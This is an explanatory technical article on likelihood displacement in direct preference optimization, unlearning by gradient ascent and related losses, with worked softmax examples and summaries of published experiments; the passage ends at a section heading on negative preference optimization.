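# Likelihood displacement in unlearning, contrastive preference losses and on-policy reinforcement learning

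## Background: preference training and falling likelihoods

Likelihood displacement occurs when a language model gives less probability to the responses its training should favour, even as the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) keeps improving. It is best known from direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. DPO widens the gap between the better answer and the worse one, often by making both less probable. Unlearning also lowers the probability of some responses, to remove knowledge from a model, and reinforcement learning lowers the probability of the model's own low-scoring answers. Whether these methods also cause likelihood displacement depends on the mechanism behind it.

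### From tokens to responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the response already written, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which makes the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it:

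$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Products of hundreds of small numbers are unwieldy, so researchers take the logarithm. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO operates on this sum. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.3. Long responses commonly have log-probabilities in the negative hundreds. A drop of 10 in log-probability makes a response about 22,000 times less probable.

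Developers usually begin with a model pretrained on a large body of text and put it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The SFT loss doesn't include bad responses, but training on it can still lower their probability because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) calls this implicit-only repulsion and contrasts it with targeted repulsion, where the loss explicitly lowers the probability of particular responses. In the paper's analysis of two competing responses, SFT lowers the bad response's probability at a rate that shrinks with the square of that probability,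 so the rate is close to zero once the response is rare. Under DPO, the rate stays roughly proportional to the probability, as long as the probability is above some floor.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. A preference pair records such a comparison. It consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$, as judged by a person or another model. The responses may come from the model being trained or from a fixed dataset, and they are often very similar. UltraFeedback, for example, is a dataset of answers from several models, judged by GPT-4. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports one UltraFeedback pair in which the preferred response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the dispreferred response is the same sentence without "the protagonist",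 and another in which both responses are the single word "Female".

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to earn a high reward, usually with the algorithm PPO. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model may drift away from such text and settle on a handful of high-scoring answers.

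Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. For any reward function $r$, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

$$\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a judge picks $y^+$ over $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference of two rewards enters, so the term in $Z(x)$, which is very expensive to estimate, cancels. Write $M_\theta$ for the margin, measured against the reference model:

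$$M_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss and its gradient are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)\right]$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)\,(g^+-g^-)\right]$$

Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of $y^+$ and $y^-$. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, so the $g^+$ term pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up, and the $g^-$ term, called the negative gradient, pushes that of the dispreferred response down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$ weights each pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model could degenerate. If training starts from the reference model, every margin is zero and every pair has weight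 1/2 (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Xu and colleagues show that with clean labels the DPO margin grows without bound, roughly as the logarithm of training time.

### Why both probabilities can fall

The loss depends on the two log-probabilities only through their difference. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair starts training with a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If training raises the preferred log-probability by 2 and lowers the dispreferred one by 8, the margin becomes 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. The margin and loss are the same if the preferred log-probability falls by 20 and the dispreferred one by 30, but the preferred response is then almost 500 million times less probable than at the start. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise states that DPO optimizes the relative margin and places no direct constraint on absolute likelihoods.

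Each gradient step applies two terms to the same parameters, one raising the likelihood of $y^+$ and the other lowering that of $y^-$, so the second term can also lower the likelihood of $y^+$. This dependence is known as gradient entanglement. Rafailov and colleagues described the gradient as raising the likelihood of preferred responses, which is true of the first term alone but not always of the full step.

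A small experiment shows how large the effect can be. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred log-probability | −247.2 | −308.3 |
| Dispreferred log-probability | −258.9 | −436.9 |
| Difference | 11.7 | 128.6 |

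The difference grew elevenfold while the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61 units. Sasaki and Sato ran up to 1,000 passes over those 100 pairs, so the size of the fall is a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary training, though others also report a fall.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect low probabilities. DPO's derivation assumes a penalty that keeps the model near the reference on every possible response. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that a different starting problem, with a penalty only on responses in the dataset, leads to exactly the same loss. In the optimal solutions to that second problem, every response in the dataset has at most $1/e$, about 37%, of its reference probability, whether judges preferred it or not. The proof assumes that some response outside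 the dataset has at least as high a reward, a mild condition when the dataset holds perhaps two of the countless possible answers to a prompt. The result shows that the DPO loss is compatible with displacement, but not whether training reaches such a solution, and Pipano and colleagues call the theoretical understanding partial.

### Definition and the 2024 findings

The name comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after training on a preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and suppose that training has reduced the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred for a single pair if

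$$\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

and for the dataset if the same inequality holds for the average over all its preferred responses. An average can fall while many individual responses rise, so the two versions need not agree. The condition on the loss rules out runs that have simply broken down. The definition does not require the dispreferred response to fall, and it is not about ranking: the preferred response often remains the more probable of the two throughout.

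When the probability of $y^+$ falls, the probability of other responses must rise. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as $y^+$, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

Razin and colleagues' simplest example uses one prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a given statement from the Persona dataset. After one pass of SFT over 1,000 prompts, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, in one setting with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the dispreferred one. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over runs with different prompts. After five steps, the probability of "Yes", which means the opposite of both trained answers, had risen by about 0.40 on average,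 and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in all eight runs with a stable loss.

The rise of "Yes" came early and partly reversed. By step 25 the largest gainer in OLMo-1B was "no" in lower case with a space before it, which counts as a different token. By step 100 this token and its capitalized form had gained 0.40 and 0.44, so the displacement had gone from catastrophic to close to benign. The drop from 0.85 to 0.01 is the largest fall between any two steps of a run, whereas the formal definition compares the start with the end. The two measures lead to different conclusions for Gemma-2B, another small model, where "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 at its worst but by step 100 was on average 0.84 above its starting probability.

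The experiment still casts doubt on several proposed causes. Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, large numbers of training samples, responses of many tokens, or the SFT phase. The first three are unlikely to explain the falls in Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on one prompt with one-token answers. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Skipping SFT did not prevent falls, although in OLMo-1B it made the drop for "No" smaller (0.98 to 0.85), and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens whose probability rose most. Razin and colleagues attribute the falls to similarity between the internal representations of preferred and dispreferred responses. According to the overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), most proposed explanations involve some kind of similarity, though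 researchers measure it in different ways.

Displacement also affected safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of unsafe prompts before DPO and 33.4% after it. In more than 70% of the training pairs, both the preferred and the dispreferred response were refusals. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement always causes such harm. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. It is less likely to be benign in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct and almost any probability they lose goes to wrong ones.

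These findings date from 2024 and come from models of one to eight billion parameters. Later work has added detail. Yang and colleagues also measured the average fall on held-out pairs, so the fall is not confined to the training data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to outlier tokens, which lower the sum for a whole response. In models that handle both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) reports that the likelihood of the preferred response first rises slightly under DPO and then declines steadily. Whether the definition applies can therefore depend on when training stops.

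### Carrying the definition to other losses

The definition requires a preferred response $y^+$, which unlearning lacks. Unlearning data consist of a forget set, whose influence developers want to remove, and often a retain set, whose influence should stay. One substitute for $y^+$ is the answers in the retain set, whose likelihoods show damage to knowledge the model should keep. Another is a sensible answer to the forget-set prompt, such as an admission of not knowing, whose likelihood shows whether probability moves there from the unwanted answer. A model could do well on either measure and badly on the other, so any claim of displacement in unlearning has to state which one it uses.

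In reinforcement learning, the natural counterpart to the preferred response is a correct or highly rewarded response. The current model generates the training responses, which change from step to step, so a fair comparison requires measuring the likelihood of the same response before and after an update. The loss also does not fall steadily as a preference loss does, so a rising average reward can replace the condition that the loss falls.

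A fall in probability can come from normalization, shared parameters, the form of the loss, or the source of the samples, and these causes need to be distinguished. Normalization lowers a response's probability whenever its competitors together gain probability, even under SFT. With shared parameters, an update aimed at one response can change the probability of another, and pushing down an unlikely response can shift probability to outputs that were already likely, which is called the squeezing effect. The form of the loss determines whether anything keeps the preferred response's probability from falling as the margin grows. The source of the samples determines whether training pushes down answers the model is already likely to give or ones it would almost never produce.

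DPO on a fixed dataset combines all four, which makes them hard to tell apart. The two-response model of Xu and colleagues cannot distinguish them either, because any probability one response loses goes to the other, and displacement requires a third response to receive it. Comparing losses can help separate them. Gradient ascent on a forget set only pushes likelihoods down, preference losses add an upward push on a chosen response, and on-policy reinforcement learning replaces the fixed responses with the model's own.

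## How pushing one response down changes the probability of others

A training step aimed at one response can change the probabilities of others through normalization and shared parameters. Normalization links the possible next tokens at one point in a text, while shared parameters also link different points and different prompts. The effect of normalization is simple enough to work out by hand.

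### A negative step on one softmax output

Suppose a model has four possible one-token answers, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The softmax computes each probability $p_i$ from a score $z_i$, called a logit. Suppose also that training can change each logit independently of the others. The derivative of the log-probability of an answer $y$ with respect to logit $z_i$ is

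$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i}=\mathbb{1}[i=y]-p_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ equals 1 for the answer $y$ itself and 0 for all others. A negative step of size $\eta$ moves the logits against this derivative:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i+\eta\,p_i-\eta\,\mathbb{1}[i=y]$$

The logit of the target $y$ falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$, and the logit of every other response rises in proportion to that response's probability.

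A step of size 1 against C raises the logits of A, B and D by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, and lowers the logit of C by 0.90. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 1.093, 0.321, 0.041 and 0.053, in the order A to D. Dividing by their sum, 1.507, gives new probabilities of about 0.725, 0.213, 0.027 and 0.035. The step lowers the probability of C, as intended, but it also lowers those of B and D, which it didn't target, so A gains more than C loses.

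The outcome depends on which answer the step targets:

| Answer | Start | Step against A | Step against C | Step against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.454 | 0.725 | 0.708 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.362 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.013 |

For small steps there is a simple rule. An answer other than the target gains probability if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y$$

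The sum of squares here is 0.435. When C is the target, the threshold is 0.335 and only A exceeds it. When A is the target, the threshold is negative, so every other answer gains.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They analysed a softmax classifier with fixed input features and proved that, whatever the starting probabilities, pushing down a target answer lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining answer. Whether the other answers rise or fall depends on the starting distribution. If all answers start equally likely, the others share the target's lost probability equally. If one answer other than the target holds nearly all the probability, that answer gains and all the others lose.

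The effect is also stronger when the target is already unlikely. In the step against D, A gains 0.108, more than twice D's initial 0.05, and about two thirds of that gain comes from B and C. Ren and Sutherland simulated a more extreme case with 50 classes, four of which started out fairly likely. A negative step against the most likely class moved its probability to the other three. A step against a class with a probability of roughly $10^{-5}$ sharply raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered that of every other class, including the other three likely ones. Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, almost all of them very unlikely in any given context, so the second case is more relevant when the dispreferred text comes from a source other than the model being trained.

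Negative steps cause trouble partly because they push harder as they succeed. The push on an answer's logit is proportional to $1-p_y$, which shrinks towards zero as SFT makes the answer certain but grows towards one as a negative step makes it rare. DPO reduces this problem by multiplying the push by a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. But according to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, this weight often doesn't reduce the push enough for "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already rejects with ease. The paper attributes squeezing to the unregulated negative gradient, not to preference optimization as such.

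### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Nearly all of these log-probabilities fell during DPO, though in some runs that of the preferred response rose briefly first.

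To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. In one run, this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. Those tokens need not form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharper predictions make a model more likely to repeat phrases.

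They also found that probabilities fell faster when a longer SFT phase came before DPO. This fits the theory, because SFT on preferred responses concentrates the model's predictions and leaves the dispreferred responses less likely at the start of DPO. To counter this, they ran SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, so that the responses DPO pushed down would start out fairly likely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons against it. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. The probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly, as the theory predicts. After six passes, the win rate with Claude as the judge had dropped to 54%, so the benefit for quality is less certain than the change in probabilities.

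In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) attributes the squeezing effect to improperly applied gradient ascent, and uses one framework for SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. A DPO update, however, contains both a negative term and a positive one, and the positive term also affects how the probabilities change.

### Adding a preferred answer

Return to the four answers and suppose that B is preferred to C, with equal weight on both. Subtracting the derivative for C from the derivative for B gives

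$$(\mathbb{1}[i=B]-p_i)-(\mathbb{1}[i=C]-p_i)=\mathbb{1}[i=B]-\mathbb{1}[i=C]$$

The softmax terms $p_i$ cancel, so a step of size 1 raises the logit of B by 1, lowers the logit of C by 1 and leaves the logits of A and D unchanged. The new probabilities of A, B, C and D are about 0.439, 0.497, 0.027 and 0.037. B's probability nearly doubles. The probabilities of A and D each fall by 27%, so A is still twelve times as likely as D, and A, the most likely answer before the step, has not gained probability from the others.

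For a small step, the log-probability of B changes at the rate $1-p_B+p_C$, which is positive unless B is already certain. Larger steps also raise B's probability, because no other logit rises as much. With free logits and single-token answers, an equally weighted pair therefore cannot lower the preferred answer's probability.

The squeezing partly returns when the negative term has more weight than the positive one. If the positive term has weight $d_w$ and the negative term has weight $d_l$, the logits also move by $\eta(d_l-d_w)p_i$, which favours likely answers when $d_l$ is larger. In the example, a negative term alone lowers B, but once a positive term is added, a small step lowers B only if the negative weight is more than 11 times the positive one.

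The result extends to longer responses if the model has a separate set of logits for every context, meaning the prompt plus the response so far. Before the first token where the two responses differ, they have the same tokens in the same contexts, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. At the first differing token, the calculation for B and C applies. After that, the contexts differ, so the preferred response's tokens receive only upward pushes. Small DPO steps would therefore always raise the preferred response's probability in such a model.

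Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the positive term cancels the squeezing effect when the two contexts are identical, and argue that squeezing still dominates when they are dissimilar. But if each context has its own logits, squeezing in a dispreferred context affects only that context. It can lower the preferred response's probability only if something links the contexts, as shared parameters do in a neural network.

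### Shared parameters and gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, coined the term gradient entanglement and worked out when it makes the preferred response fall. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ again be the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. For a general preference loss, one training step changes the parameters by

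$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(d_w\,g^+-d_l\,g^-)$$

The loss determines the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$. In DPO they are equal. To a first approximation, the change in a response's log-probability is the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx\eta\left(d_w\|g^+\|^2-d_l\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\approx\eta\left(d_w\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-d_l\|g^-\|^2\right)$$

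The inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ measures how far a change that raises one response also raises the other. With positive weights, the preferred response rises if

$$\langle g^+,g^-\rangle<\frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g^+\|^2$$

and the dispreferred response falls if $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle<\frac{d_l}{d_w}\|g^-\|^2$.

Suppose the squared norms are $\|g^+\|^2=1$ and $\|g^-\|^2=4$, and the inner product is 1.5. With both weights equal to 1, the preferred log-probability changes by $1-1.5=-0.5$ and the dispreferred one by $1.5-4=-2.5$, in units of $\eta$. Both fall, but the margin grows by 2, so the loss decreases. Doubling the preferred response's weight makes the changes $2-1.5=0.5$ and $3-4=-1$, so both move in the intended direction. If the ratio of preferred to dispreferred weight, $d_w/d_l$, is too high (above 4/1.5, about 2.67), the dispreferred log-probability also rises.

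Double weight works here because the dispreferred gradient is twice as long as the preferred one. Setting $d_w/d_l=\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$ satisfies both conditions for any pair whose gradients don't point in exactly the same direction, and Yuan and colleagues propose a training rule based on this ratio. They also report that the dispreferred gradient is often longer, which makes it more likely that both probabilities will fall, since the other response's gradient then pushes on the preferred response more strongly than its own does.

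Entanglement can also raise the probability of both responses. In two of Yuan and colleagues' runs on TL;DR, a dataset for summarizing posts, the margin between the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities grew, but both log-probabilities ended higher in one run and lower in the other. When the loss weights the two responses equally, the margin never shrinks to first order, so the preferred response's probability cannot fall while the dispreferred one's rises.

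Inner products are large partly because the two responses often share words. Suppose the preferred response is "Positive sentiment" and the dispreferred one is "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The upward push on the logit of "sentiment" is then $1-0.9=0.1$, and the downward push is $1-0.6=0.4$. If both pushes act on the same parameters, they lower the logit by a net 0.3, and "sentiment" becomes less likely in the preferred response too. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming the shared ending is more likely after the preferred word. A longer shared ending makes the preferred response's probability fall further.

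An experiment tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets, using several response formats. The log-probability of the preferred response rose when the responses were single words. It fell when both responses ended in "sentiment", and fell further when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". In a format with shared words on both sides of the label, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in somewhat opposite directions, while the gradients for identical words were very similar, with cosine similarities close to 1 for some tokens.

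In this experiment's two formats with shared endings, the preferred response's probability fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition covers one pair at a time, whereas training alternates among many. Razin and colleagues show in a simplified model that training on other prompts can lower the probability of a preferred answer even when the answers to those prompts differ from it. So the condition explains how both responses can become less likely, but it does not reliably predict the outcome of a whole training run.

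### Why single-token pairs can still fail

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO on single-token pairs raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one. In Razin and colleagues' OLMo-1B experiment, however, the probability of the preferred answer "No" fell nearly to zero. Both results can be right because they concern different sets of trainable parameters.

The last step of a language model computes each logit as an inner product:

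$$z_i=\langle W_i,h\rangle$$

The earlier layers compute the hidden embedding $h$ from the text so far, and the last layer stores an unembedding $W_i$ for each token $i$. Yuan and colleagues' theorem assumes that $h$ is fixed and that only the unembeddings change. A step on the pair B over C then adds a multiple of $h$ to $W_B$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_C$. The logit of B rises by $\eta\|h\|^2$, the logit of C falls by the same amount, and the other logits do not change. This is the same as the free-logit calculation except for the step size, so the probability of B must rise. The theorem also assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens, but the direction of the change does not depend on that. Razin and colleagues prove that with a fixed hidden embedding the preferred token never loses probability.

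In ordinary training $h$ changes too. The gradient of $\log p_B-\log p_C$ with respect to $h$ is $W_B-W_C$, so a step moves $h$ in that direction, and every logit changes by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\langle W_i,\,W_B-W_C\rangle$$

The probabilities of A and D now change too, although neither response is in the pair. If A's unembedding has a larger component along $W_B-W_C$ than B's does, A's probability rises relative to B's.

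A small example shows how the preferred answer B can lose probability. Let the unembedding vectors be $W_A=(-2,-1,1)$, $W_B=(2,0,0)$, $W_C=(2,1,0)$ and $W_D=(0,0,0)$. A hidden embedding $h$ of about $(0.80,-0.92,3.18)$ gives the same starting probabilities as before. B and C share a large first coordinate, as two words of similar meaning might, while A has the opposite sign there. The shared coordinate cancels in $W_B-W_C=(0,-1,0)$, leaving only the minor difference between B and C. Moving $h$ by this vector, with the unembeddings fixed, raises the logit of A by 1, lowers that of C by 1 and leaves those of B and D unchanged. The new probabilities of A, B, C and D are about 0.829, 0.127, 0.019 and 0.025. B has lost half its probability, while A has gained. With free logits, the same pair raised B to 0.497.

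When both $h$ and the unembeddings can change, the two effects add up. The log-probability of B changes at a rate proportional to

$$\|h\|^2\,(1-p_B+p_C)+\left\langle W_B-\bar W,\;W_B-W_C\right\rangle,\qquad \bar W=\sum_i p_i W_i$$

The first term comes from the unembeddings and pushes B's probability up. The second comes from the hidden embedding and can have either sign. Displacement occurs when the second term is negative and outweighs the first. This regroups the terms of a theorem by Razin and colleagues. In their analysis, B's probability falls because $W_B$ and $W_C$ are similar and because other likely tokens have unembeddings that align with the difference between the two. In the models they studied, this difference often had a relatively large component perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding. Since directions among unembeddings tend to reflect meaning, probability can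 move to tokens that are unrelated or opposite in meaning to the preferred one. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

A trainable hidden embedding makes displacement possible but not inevitable. Yuan and colleagues don't mention freezing any layers in their GPT-2 experiment, yet the probability of the preferred single-word labels rose. The formula also simplifies by treating $h$ as a parameter that training adjusts directly. In a real network, $h$ changes only when the earlier layers change, which also affects the hidden embeddings of other texts. Experiments are therefore needed to compare the sizes of the two terms.

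### Longer responses and the CHES score

Frozen hidden embeddings protect only single-token answers. In longer responses, the last layer is itself a shared set of parameters, because the same unembeddings convert the hidden embedding at every position into logits. Let $h_k^+$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h_{k'}^-$ the corresponding one for the dispreferred response. The last layer's part of the gradient inner product is

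$$\langle g^+,g^-\rangle_{W}=\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha_{k,k'}^{-}\,\langle h_k^+,h_{k'}^-\rangle$$

Each coefficient $\alpha_{k,k'}^{-}$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends on the two tokens and the model's predictions at the two positions. For example, it is positive when the two tokens are the same and the model gives that token a probability below 1 at both positions. The expression for $\|g^+\|^2$ has the same form, with the preferred response in both places.

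Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive across the models and datasets they examined. They replaced all of them with 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^+,\;\sum_{k'}h_{k'}^-\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_k^+\Big\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for equal weights, under which the preferred response becomes less likely if $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^+\|^2$ is positive. CHES replaces the gradients with summed hidden embeddings, so computing it takes only one forward pass over the data. The score is always zero for single-token pairs, because the model predicts both answers from the same hidden embedding. It is therefore the same for "No" over "Never" as for "Yes" over "No", and only the unembeddings distinguish such pairs.

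To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained models on each subset separately with DPO. In every model, the higher a subset's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, without exception. On the lowest-scoring subsets, that probability rose. Two other measures of similarity did not predict the falls: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Similar wording therefore predicts displacement poorly in ordinary preference data, even though shared endings caused it in the sentiment experiment, where the responses differed by one word.

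Scores are often high when the dispreferred response is longer than the preferred one. More than 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so each extra dispreferred token tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length before using it to filter data.

They applied the filter to the safety training that had made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse far fewer unsafe prompts. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers both tended to score high. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

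## Unlearning by gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Unlearning isolates the negative gradient, because its simplest loss lowers the probability of certain answers without training the model to raise any others. Developers use it to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material that a model memorized during training. Privacy laws in the European Union and California also let people demand the deletion of their data. The surest method is to train a new model without the unwanted data, called the forget set, but this usually costs too much. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the retrained model as a target, so fine-tuning should make the existing model behave as if it had never seen the forget set.

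This target limits how far probabilities should fall. A model that never saw a certain biography still gives its sentences some probability, because they are ordinary English and some of the facts are easy to guess, so unlearning can leave an answer's probability too low as well as too high. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to erase the targeted knowledge as completely as possible, and by that standard a lower probability is always better. The choice of aim affects which methods look best on benchmarks.

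### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent takes the SFT loss on the forget set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FG}}$ and reverses its sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{FG}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent is meant to undo training by lowering these log-probabilities, which training raised. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, argues that it does not invert the original training. That training started from different parameters and mixed the forget set with everything else the model learned, so climbing the loss from the final parameters does not retrace its path.

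The SFT loss cannot go below zero because no probability exceeds one, but the gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound because a log-probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Halving an answer's probability lowers the gradient-ascent loss by about 0.69, whether the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from $10^{-50}$ to half of that. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by lowering an answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving that answer.

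The missing bound would matter less if the gradient faded as the answer became rare. Zhang and colleagues use a linear classifier to show that it does not. The classifier has a weight vector $\theta_l$ for each class $l$, computes the logit of that class as the inner product $\langle\theta_l,x\rangle$, and passes the logits through a softmax. If $l$ is the class to forget and $p_l$ its current probability, the gradient is

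$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=(1-p_l)\,x$$

Once $p_l$ is close to zero, the gradient is almost exactly $x$. Each further step of size $\eta$ subtracts about $\eta x$ from $\theta_l$ and lowers the logit by about $\eta\|x\|^2$. With $\|x\| = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the logit falls by about 10 in 100 steps and about 100 in 1,000 steps. The distance from the starting model therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by divergence at linear speed. They note that the model may first move closer to the retrained one, but the updates continue past that point and eventually send the parameters to infinity.

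In the same classifier, the damage can spread to other inputs. Subtracting $\eta x$ from $\theta_l$ changes the logit of class $l$ on any other input $x'$ by $-\eta\langle x,x'\rangle$. If the inner product is 0.05, that logit falls by 5 over the same 1,000 steps. A small overlap between forgotten and retained material is harmless in a short run, but it can cause a large error if the updates never shrink.

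Wang and colleagues attribute the problem with gradient ascent to a factor of $1/p$. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, which seems to put ever more weight on tokens that the model has already unlearned. In a softmax, however, the gradient of $p$ with respect to the logits contains a factor of $p$, which cancels the $1/p$. The gradient on the token's own logit therefore stays bounded as $p$ falls, although it does not shrink to zero.

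In language models, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent quickly drove general performance to zero. The match with the retrained model briefly improved and then worsened, and the model began to produce gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) likewise attributes collapse to gradient ascent's divergence, and proposes mixing in losses on safe answers to redirect the training.

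### Deriving negative preference optimization

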